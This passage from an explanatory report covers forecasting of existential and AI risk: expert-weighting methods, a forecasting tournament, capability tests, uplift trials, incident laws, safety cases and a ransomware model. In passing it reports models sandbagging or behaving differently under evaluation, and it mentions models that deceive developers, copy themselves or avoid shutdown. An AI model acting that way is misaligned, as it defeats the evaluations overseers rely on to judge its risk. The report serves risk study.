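The sum runs over the four bins and is zero when the shares match exactly. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To find it, the organisers multiply the mismatch by twice the number of questions and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score. For each question, the organisers choose a span slightly wider than needed to cover every expert's range and the true answer. They then measure how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is than an even spread across that span. An expert whose 90% range covers a quarter of the span scores about 0.95, and one whose range covers a twentieth scores about 2.4. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration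 multiplied by information, but is zero if calibration is below a cut-off.

In this invented example, three experts answer ten test questions and the cut-off is 0.05.

| Expert | Truths in each of the four bins | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 60% |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.4 | 0% |
| C | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.31 | 1.4 | 40% |

Expert B gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, when a well-calibrated expert would expect about one. If the three experts then put the chance of some disaster at 10%, 60% and 20%, a simple average gives 30%, and Cooke's weights give 14%. The weights depend mostly on calibration here, because the experts' calibration scores differ by a factor of several hundred and their information scores by a factor of less than three. B's narrow ranges therefore can't make up for its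 overconfidence.

Performance weights naturally look good on the questions used to set them. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested them on other questions, using 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They set the weights with 80% of each study's test questions, scored the combined forecast on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies when scored by the product of calibration and information. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 1,000 times.

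Performance weighting did better because its forecasts were more precise. With enough questions to set the weights, they were about twice as informative as equally weighted forecasts, but somewhat less well calibrated. That trade-off is good for a planner who needs a usable range, but worse for extreme risks, where the serious mistake is a narrow range that leaves out the disaster.

A more basic objection is that the test questions may not resemble the real one. Willy Aspinall has used Cooke's method to advise on the danger from a volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, which began erupting in 1995. The test questions there are similar to the real ones because both are about eruptions, and some of the real answers are soon known. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used the method with 22 experts to estimate how much the ice sheets could raise sea level by 2100 and later. Test questions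 can cover recent ice loss, but no scientist has watched a large ice sheet collapse, and experts who estimate recent loss well may not be good at predicting a collapse. Nobody can write a test question that closely resembles a question about human extinction. Cross-validation doesn't help with this, because it only compares test questions with other test questions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

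The psychologist Philip Tetlock also selected people by their results, but did not require them to be experts. In forecasting contests funded by the American government, he and his colleagues identified superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. About 1.5% of 14,300 participants reached this standard over more than a decade, according to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024). The questions covered topics such as foreign elections and the price of gold, and most had answers within two years.

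Testing whether that skill extends to the year 2100 raises Cooke's problem of test questions again, as the people who ran the contests knew. In March 2022, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments were "misaligned" with the goal of useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good short-run proxies are hard to find. That June, Karger, Tetlock and colleagues started a tournament designed around these difficulties.

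The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament ran until October with 169 people. The institute counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute reverses the two numbers, which must be a mistake, since the summary's own table has 88 superforecasters answering a single question. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or climate change, in universities, industry and think tanks.

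Karger described the design in Rodriguez and Harris's podcast interview *#200* (2024). The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The tournament then had four stages:

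1. Everyone made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and they revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which discussed the questions again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

Participants wrote down their reasons throughout, about five million words in all.

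It is hard to pay people for accurate forecasts about 2100 because the outcomes won't be known for decades. The organisers set aside money to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030, and gave prizes to people whose teammates found their explanations most useful. For the long-run questions they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts and earn more for coming close. In a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people scored against superforecasters' answers were about as accurate on short-run questions as people paid for being right, and both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive. On questions about 2100, however, reciprocal scoring could just as easily reward participants for predicting a mistake that the forecasters share.

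The medians for 2100 were as follows. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are those who specialise in the subject.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from causes outside human control | 0.004% | 0.0043% |

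The last row gives the most reason to trust the method. Asteroids and eruptions have a long physical record, and the two groups gave almost the same answer. That answer also fits the tighter of the limits that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from how long humans have survived, about 0.009% over the same period. *The Extinction Tournament*, Astral Codex Ten's 2023 commentary on the results, found the same pattern elsewhere. The groups were close on global warming and on how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, but they disagreed about events that had never happened.

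The experts were not more pessimistic about every risk, but people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Karger thought this might reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is. The pattern might also be reasonable if the risks are linked, for instance if better AI makes engineered pathogens easier to build.

The two groups disagreed much less about when advanced AI would arrive than about its consequences. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2–3%. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by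 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Agreement about timing would therefore still have left the experts' estimate six times as high.

### Why did four months of argument change so little?

Before discussion, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points had roughly halved, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. The ratio is the relevant comparison for calculating expected deaths. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, treated the tournament as the best available source on future biological catastrophes, and Karger and Rodriguez noted that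 his results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used.

Even the partial convergence is hard to interpret. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thought those who left would probably not have changed their views much anyway, but he called the dropout a big problem for measuring changes of mind.

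The tournament's format probably contributed too. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, said the organisers had spread the efforts at persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he dealt with. Another participant complained that feedback arrived so late that they had forgotten their own reasoning.

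Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer the less flattering explanation that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already thought. Ideal reasoners should have moved closer together after sharing their evidence for four months, but people with this bias would not, especially on questions so distant that they will never be confronted with the answer. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. This is suggestive, but someone who sincerely believes the danger will come late would also make extreme forecasts only for the long run.

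Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, though that second group had only five members. Scoring well on this measure may not mean that someone is a better forecaster. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other.

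Neither group was a random sample, and the 3% figure for AI comes from just 29 people. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long prioritised existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That might push the experts' figures up. But Karger suspected that some of the most worried experts had been too busy working on the risks to join. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so the superforecasters who did join may also have been more worried than most.

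### What the short-run questions have shown so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the answers to the 38 questions that could be resolved by 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public.

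However, the typical member of either group failed to beat two simple rules. One was to forecast no change, and the other was to extend the recent trend. These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or things that change slowly. The result is a warning about individual judgement, but the same rules would be useless for extreme risks. Someone who always forecast no change would be right every year until a catastrophe happened, but would never predict one.

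Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. The improvement from taking the median is probably the tournament's most useful result for an official choosing between one distinguished adviser and the median of twenty competent ones.

The biggest misses were on AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

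| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

By late 2026 AI systems were proving conjectures that professional mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The experts have therefore been less wrong than the superforecasters about the pace of AI. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.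 Experts may tend to expect too much of the technology they work on, and that optimism would make their forecasts look insightful when a field speeds up, as AI has.

Short-run accuracy has so far not shown whose long-run forecasts to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Karger had expected something like this, because people who disagreed strongly about extinction had made fairly similar forecasts for the next few years. He said that the start of an exponential curve is very hard to tell from a flat line. More questions will have answers in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

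Humanity's survival to 2100 would not settle the main dispute. Like the years without nuclear war, it would barely distinguish between two low probabilities, favouring 0.38% over 3% by only 1.03 to 1. We could tell the two apart with reasonable confidence only if there were about 100 independent risks of this kind, each rated at 3% by one group and 0.38% by the other, and none of them happened.

### Putting the two sides in one room

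Some critics of the tournament thought the participants had not engaged deeply enough. In April and May 2023, the organisers tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI worked together to find out exactly where they differed and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the result.

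Eleven of the participants were "concerned" domain experts. The other eleven were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and summarised each other's arguments well. They also forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which included both extinction and a collapse lasting a million years. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20% over the project, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

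So a lack of engagement does not explain the gap. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI, not because of anything the sceptics had told them.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. A person cannot expect a crux to raise or lower their estimate overall, because their possible later estimates, weighted by probability, must average out to the present one. Suppose someone puts a risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of good news that would lower the estimate to 6.2%. Not getting that news must then raise it to 29.7%, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 is 25. But two people who expect different answers can each think that the answer will probably bring their estimates closer together.

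One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The sceptics put the chance of such a finding by 2030 at about 1%, but said it would raise their own estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. They gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and much more to demonstrations, while the concerned group gave more weight to theory.

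Much of the dispute was about timing. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included a halving of the population and very low human well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%.

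The sceptics were therefore not saying that AI is safe. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Similarly, when participants in the earlier tournament were asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share.

### Do people mean it when they say 1%?

Anyone who relies on these figures is assuming that a person who says 0.38% means something different from a person who says 0.0038%, and there is little evidence for that. Most research on forecasting uses questions whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, a range where people have everyday experience.

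In a survey that ran alongside the tournament, several hundred members of the public gave a median chance of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both medians fall between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers. The researchers then showed the same people a list of eight or ten unlikely events with their known probabilities, and asked again. The median for AI fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower, and the median for any cause to 1 in 15 million.

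The lower numbers are not reliable evidence of the public's real opinion. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people picked the lowest probability left. They seem to have meant "very unlikely" rather than a specific probability. People asked for a percentage may answer 1% or 2% for the same reason. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then head of the American competition regulator, who described herself as an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%.

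Reference events can also help people estimate small probabilities. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the correct figure of about one in 50,000. Because researchers know the true rates for causes of death, they can test which ways of asking produce the most accurate answers. Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov is leading experiments of this kind, and in early results some formats did better than others.

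When Karger gave the interview, nobody had tested the list of events on the superforecasters or the experts. One of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect on them, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts already had a considered view. That seems right, but an effect smaller than the factor of 600,000 seen in the public could still be large. A minister can reasonably conclude from the tournament that informed people consider extinction from AI much more likely than extinction from an asteroid, but the 0.38% estimate is not precise to two digits and may not be precise even to one.

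### Newer panels and machine forecasters

Later panels have mostly answered narrower questions. In a 2025 study of AI and biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, that kills more than 100,000. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year. That forecast rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of expert virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and fell back to 0.4% if there were also safeguards on AI models and checks on synthetic DNA orders. Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists before 2030, but the evidence suggested that a model had already done so in the spring of 2025.

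As with the model of missile submarines, the comparison between risk estimates is more useful than their absolute size. An official who distrusts the 0.3% estimate can still learn that the panel thought the safeguards would remove most of the added danger. The panel's mistake about timing also matters less here, because the organisers asked both when AI would reach that level and what would follow if it did.

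Choosing experts is difficult when a field doesn't agree on who they are. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that many highly skilled researchers knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. The people least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried. Knowing the arguments might make them worry more, or perhaps only people who are already worried read them. In either case, a panel of machine-learning researchers and a panel of safety researchers will probably give different answers, so the choice of panel partly determines the result.

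By 2026 AI systems were competing with human forecasters, and the evidence on how good these systems are is mixed. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports four quarterly contests, from mid-2024 to mid-2025, between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots. The professionals scored higher each time, although one of the four margins could have been due to chance. They were also still ahead of individual bots on the organisers' current leaderboard. In July 2026, however, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own ongoing test.

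Some of that test's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on an outcome and the price serves as a forecast. The forecasters being tested can see the price, and Dominus (2026) checked in *The copier line* whether they improved on it. Of the 527 human and machine forecasters on the leaderboard that August, 442 did worse than they would have by copying the price. After a correction for the number of tests, none did better, including the superforecasters' median. Forecasters can't rely on a market price for human extinction, because traders who bet on it could never collect their winnings and so have no incentive to price it accurately.

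## What counts as evidence for AI risks that have no precedent?

The forecasters in the tournament disagreed far more about AI than about asteroids, which have left a long physical record. AI has no such record, and the systems that might cause a catastrophe may not exist yet. Officials therefore have to decide what else to accept as evidence and how much of it they need before they act.

AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may lock in rules that do nothing or cause harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". The report grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, and experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies advised on it.

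Some governments apply their strictest rules only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. These rules miss the improvements developers can now make by giving a model more computing power while it works on an answer. But waiting for more evidence is also risky, because the existing evidence goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues used research published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Within a year, agents were often finishing tasks that take a person a day. Bengio and colleagues' judgement that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for "loss of control", in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, rests on the same research and may also be out of date.

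### Testing what a model can do

The most common substitute for a historical record is a capability test, which measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as finding a flaw in software or solving a virologist's laboratory problems. Developers link the results to "if-then" commitments to add safeguards or withhold a model if it crosses a threshold. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

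That year several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Nobody had shown that the models were dangerous, so the developers acted on much less evidence than most regulators require.

Test scores can mislead in either direction. Models can sometimes reach the right answer on a multiple-choice test by a shortcut, so the score overstates their ability. Good performance on a test may also not carry over to real use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic. The models' error rate rose by 10–30 percentage points, and they more often endorsed conspiracy theories or gave dangerous medical advice, but their scores on standard tests barely changed.

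A model that completes a dangerous task in testing clearly has the ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in some experiments they have performed worse when tested, which researchers call "sandbagging". Human testers may also lack the time, skill or access to find what a model can do. For extreme risks, underestimating a model's abilities is a more serious mistake than overestimating them.

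Even a perfect test would measure ability rather than risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the AI safety organisation SaferAI, argues that companies using if-then thresholds never estimate the harm, so they can't tell how much their safeguards reduce it or whether the reduction is enough.

### Do novices do better with AI?

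Controlled trials come closer to showing whether people can do more harm with AI than without it, which is what officials want to know. Researchers give one group an AI model and the internet, give another group only the internet, and measure the difference in results, which they call "uplift".

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it. But writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a harder test, in which 153 novices did laboratory work that resembles the steps of building a virus from its genetic material. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

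This result is evidence against a large effect, but not against a moderate one. So few people in either group succeeded that a trial of this size would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

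The trial took place in the summer of 2025, a few months after a model apparently matched expert virologists on a written troubleshooting test. An official who saw only the test would have worried much more than one who saw only the trial. Neither result shows what a determined group could do with a year to practise, or with the models of late 2026. Murray and colleagues add that such trials are expensive, that nobody can run a realistic one on state-backed spies, and that they measure only models that already exist.

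### Incidents, inspectors and safety cases

Reports of real incidents could inform models of AI risk, as counts of false alarms did for models of nuclear war. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The Act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to assess what the Californian law and similar new rules would achieve.

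The legal definition of an incident will limit what the reports can show. California lists four kinds, and three of them require that someone has been harmed. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many near misses would fit none of these. Companies can also report only the incidents they notice, so a rise in reports might mean that models had become more dangerous or that companies had become better at detecting incidents.

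Some of the most useful evidence stays inside AI companies, which often have more capable models than the ones they sell. Outside evaluators have begun to work inside these companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a testing organisation, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

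These evaluators can follow a model through its development instead of first examining it just before release. But they work inside the company by agreement, and a company that expected a damaging report might not renew that agreement. METR now works inside two of the leading developers, so a blind spot in its methods could affect the assessment of both.

Developers can also write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases. In a typical case, a developer might argue that a model cannot help a novice make a weapon, or that it could but safeguards would prevent it from doing so. The format puts the burden of proof on the developer and lets critics challenge particular steps in the argument.

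An argument that an AI system is safe may itself be wrong, a problem Ord and colleagues also found with the safety arguments for particle colliders. Physicists could at least cite billions of years of cosmic rays as evidence, but AI developers have nothing comparable. Calling a system "acceptably safe" also requires a standard for how much risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues report that company frameworks, unlike those in aviation and nuclear power, typically set no numerical limit on risk, and that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

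Combining capability tests, embedded evaluators and safety cases gives limited extra assurance, because the evaluators run the tests and the safety cases cite the results. If a model can recognise a test and behave differently during it, that could undermine all three, just as one harmless rocket could mislead both the satellites and the radar.

### A ransomware model, step by step

Murray and colleagues tried to turn test scores into an estimate of harm. They built nine models of cyber attacks that work much like the fault trees and event trees used for nuclear war. In one, a gang of about ten skilled criminals breaks into a company with 75–250 employees, steals its data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom.

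They first estimated the harm in a world where AI gives the gangs no real help.

| Factor | Most likely value | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 10 | Industry reports on ransomware groups |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | Working time and income needs of a gang |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Probabilities for each step of an attack |
| Cost of a successful attack | $0.8 million | Surveys of ransoms and recovery costs |

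Multiplying the four gives about $102 million a year.

Most of these values depend on several assumptions. To reach ten gangs, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 criminal affiliates who use ransomware supplied by others, and assumed that about 200 were organised teams. They then kept the 40% that attack companies of this size, the 40% of those that both steal and encrypt data, and the 29% of those that get in through a flaw in internet-facing software. Other reasonable choices gave between 1 and 40 gangs. Three methods of estimating the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and Murray and colleagues settled on 200. The 6.4% combines the probabilities of success at 11 steps, from scanning for victims to encrypting their files, each conditional on success at the step before.

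They then added AI, first ranking tasks from two hacking tests by difficulty. Cybench has 40 competition puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. For each of several tasks, they asked cybersecurity experts to imagine criminals with an AI system that could solve everything up to that task. The experts estimated how many gangs there would be, how often they would attack, and how likely each step would be to succeed. Nine of the 43 experts approached took part, following the IDEA protocol, in which they made private estimates before and after a discussion.

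This is demanding work, since the ransomware model alone required about 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. One expert gave a value only a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues replaced the experts with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five invented specialists. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware model to compare them with the human experts.

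A computer then drew 100,000 random combinations from the simulated experts' ranges. With the best AI of October 2025, 90% of the results fell between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year, a 200-fold range, and the most likely value was $103 million. With AI that could solve the hardest of the selected tasks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion and the most likely value was $196 million. The baseline of $102 million is a simple product of best guesses, while the other figures come from a simulation, so the $1 million difference between the baseline and the $103 million figure does not measure how much AI added.

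The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. As in the tournament, the choice of panel partly determined the answer. In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' estimates implied that AI reduced the harm. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to answers suggesting that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to ranges that were too narrow. Leaving out rare, very expensive attacks lowered the average harm even if nothing else changed.

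Murray and colleagues advise against using the ransomware model's exact numbers for decisions, which seems right because the model leaves out any improvement in defences and assumes that criminals can get round every safeguard on the AI. It is mainly useful for showing where people disagree. Two experts who argue about whether AI makes crime "much worse" may never settle it, but if they disagree about the number of gangs, police records might help. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks for this reason. These are diagrams of linked probabilities, like the ones behind the ransomware model. Analysts can update the experts' first guesses as observations come in. So far, few people have used these networks for AI risk.

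Ransomware is close to the best case for this method because companies suffer thousands of attacks a year. Even so, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) identifies scarce data and rapid change as major problems for cyber risk models. An attack that has never happened has a baseline of zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero, so the analyst would have to invent the number of attackers and attempts. Murray and colleagues say that wholly new threats need a different approach, and loss of control is one of these threats.

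### Where the British government files AI

British officials have not tried to quantify AI risk as a whole. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* includes AI as one of 26 long-term challenges. Officials considered probabilities less useful for risks that are continuous and spread across society, so they used workshops, scenarios and maps of how one risk affects another. The AI map links AI to bioweapons, cyber attacks, organised crime, fraud and disinformation. The longer-term uncertainties include job losses and an AI arms race between countries. The entry has no scenario in which people lose control of an AI system.

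The government was asked in a parliamentary question on 20 February 2026 whether the next National Risk Register would include such scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office five days later but did not say whether they would be added. He said that the government kept all the register's risks under review and that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which did include loss of control, but he gave no likelihood or impact for that risk.

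The UK Government's guide to the July edition describes seven new entries, including a widespread digital failure, two risks to data infrastructure and interference in democracy. Loss of control is not among them. The guide treats AI as a chronic risk that also makes other risks worse, for example by making cyber attacks faster and easier for beginners.

Treating AI as an amplifier works well when the harm comes through an event already in the register. A hospital hit by ransomware needs the same backups whether or not AI wrote the code, and officials can raise the likelihood score for cyber attacks as AI improves. But if an AI system itself caused the emergency, the register might have no entry to adjust. The "chronic" label also fits this case poorly, since a loss of control could be sudden.

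The label matters because a risk on the main matrix has a lead department, a reasonable worst-case scenario and a panel of outside experts to challenge it. The science department may be doing similar work on its own register, but the local planners and companies that use the national register would not see that scenario. The best argument for leaving the risk off the matrix is that nobody yet knows what a realistic scenario would look like, and a bad one can mislead planners, as the scenario based on SARS did before Covid-19.

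### How much proof should a government wait for?

Researchers who broadly agree about the state of the evidence still disagree about how much a government needs before it acts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that if regulators demand too much proof, they will systematically neglect some risks, because companies decide what to disclose and researchers find it easier to study harms that are measurable and have happened before. The paper also points out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

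The tobacco comparison shows that people can demand evidence in bad faith, but it does not show that they are doing so now. By the mid-1960s scientists had strong statistical evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and nobody has evidence of that kind for an AI catastrophe. The point about skewed research is stronger, because it applies even when everyone is honest. If regulators act only on documented harms, and researchers mostly document familiar ones, an unfamiliar risk will look small even if it is large.

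Casper and colleagues conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, and they list 15 ways to do it. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, although they start from the view that policy should follow the evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harm after release, protect outside researchers from legal threats and require companies to disclose their safety practices. These rules partly avoid the evidence dilemma because they are useful even if the risk turns out to be small. Governments would still have to decide whether to restrict a model before the evidence arrives.

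Other critics want governments to deal with proven harms first. In 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors responded to an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. They argued that talk of hypothetical future dangers distracted from harms AI companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers, mass data theft and the spread of synthetic media. Their complaint about where attention goes has some basis. The 2026 international report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that company safety frameworks put less emphasis on non-consensual intimate images, a harm with many known victims.

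Officials can check whether measures against proven harms work, so putting those harms first is a reasonable way to divide a limited enforcement budget. But it is a poor way to decide what to investigate, because unprecedented risks would always come last, and proof of an existential catastrophe would arrive too late to use.

Better reporting could in principle serve both sides, but California's law focuses mainly on catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state will therefore learn little from these reports about most of the harms that Gebru and Bender described.

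## Should an official assessment state a probability?

A British minister told Parliament that the science department's AI risk register covers loss of control, but he gave no likelihood for it. Two American studies argue that official advice should leave out such numbers, or at least not rely on them. Their critics reply that anyone who decides how much to spend on a risk is already using a probability, whether or not they write it down.

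### JASON's three answers

In 2009 the US Department of Defense asked JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, how well the country could anticipate catastrophic terrorism, such as an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. Officials wanted to act long before an attack, and researchers had begun to offer them predictive models. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009) answers three questions.

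1. Can scientific models accurately anticipate such attacks? JASON found no credible documented method and no reliable measure of accuracy. Engineering and the natural sciences offered some guidance on parts of the risk, but the social science models were too undeveloped for anyone to judge their usefulness.
2. Do collaborative experiments help, such as strategy games that bring analysts and outside experts together? JASON thought their value was limited, because they assume that poor communication is the main obstacle, and nobody had shown that.
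3. Do officials need academics when making decisions in real time? JASON considered knowledge of the subject and practical experience highly valuable, but academics are not the only people who have them. It saw no evidence that academics were better or worse at this work than others.

The first answer depends on validation, or checking a model against what happens. A weather forecaster with a bad model finds out within days. Someone who models nuclear terrorism has no outcomes to compare with the model, and JASON held that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". Unlike earthquakes, terrorists also adapt to defences, so a model that fitted past attacks could fail as soon as officials acted on it.

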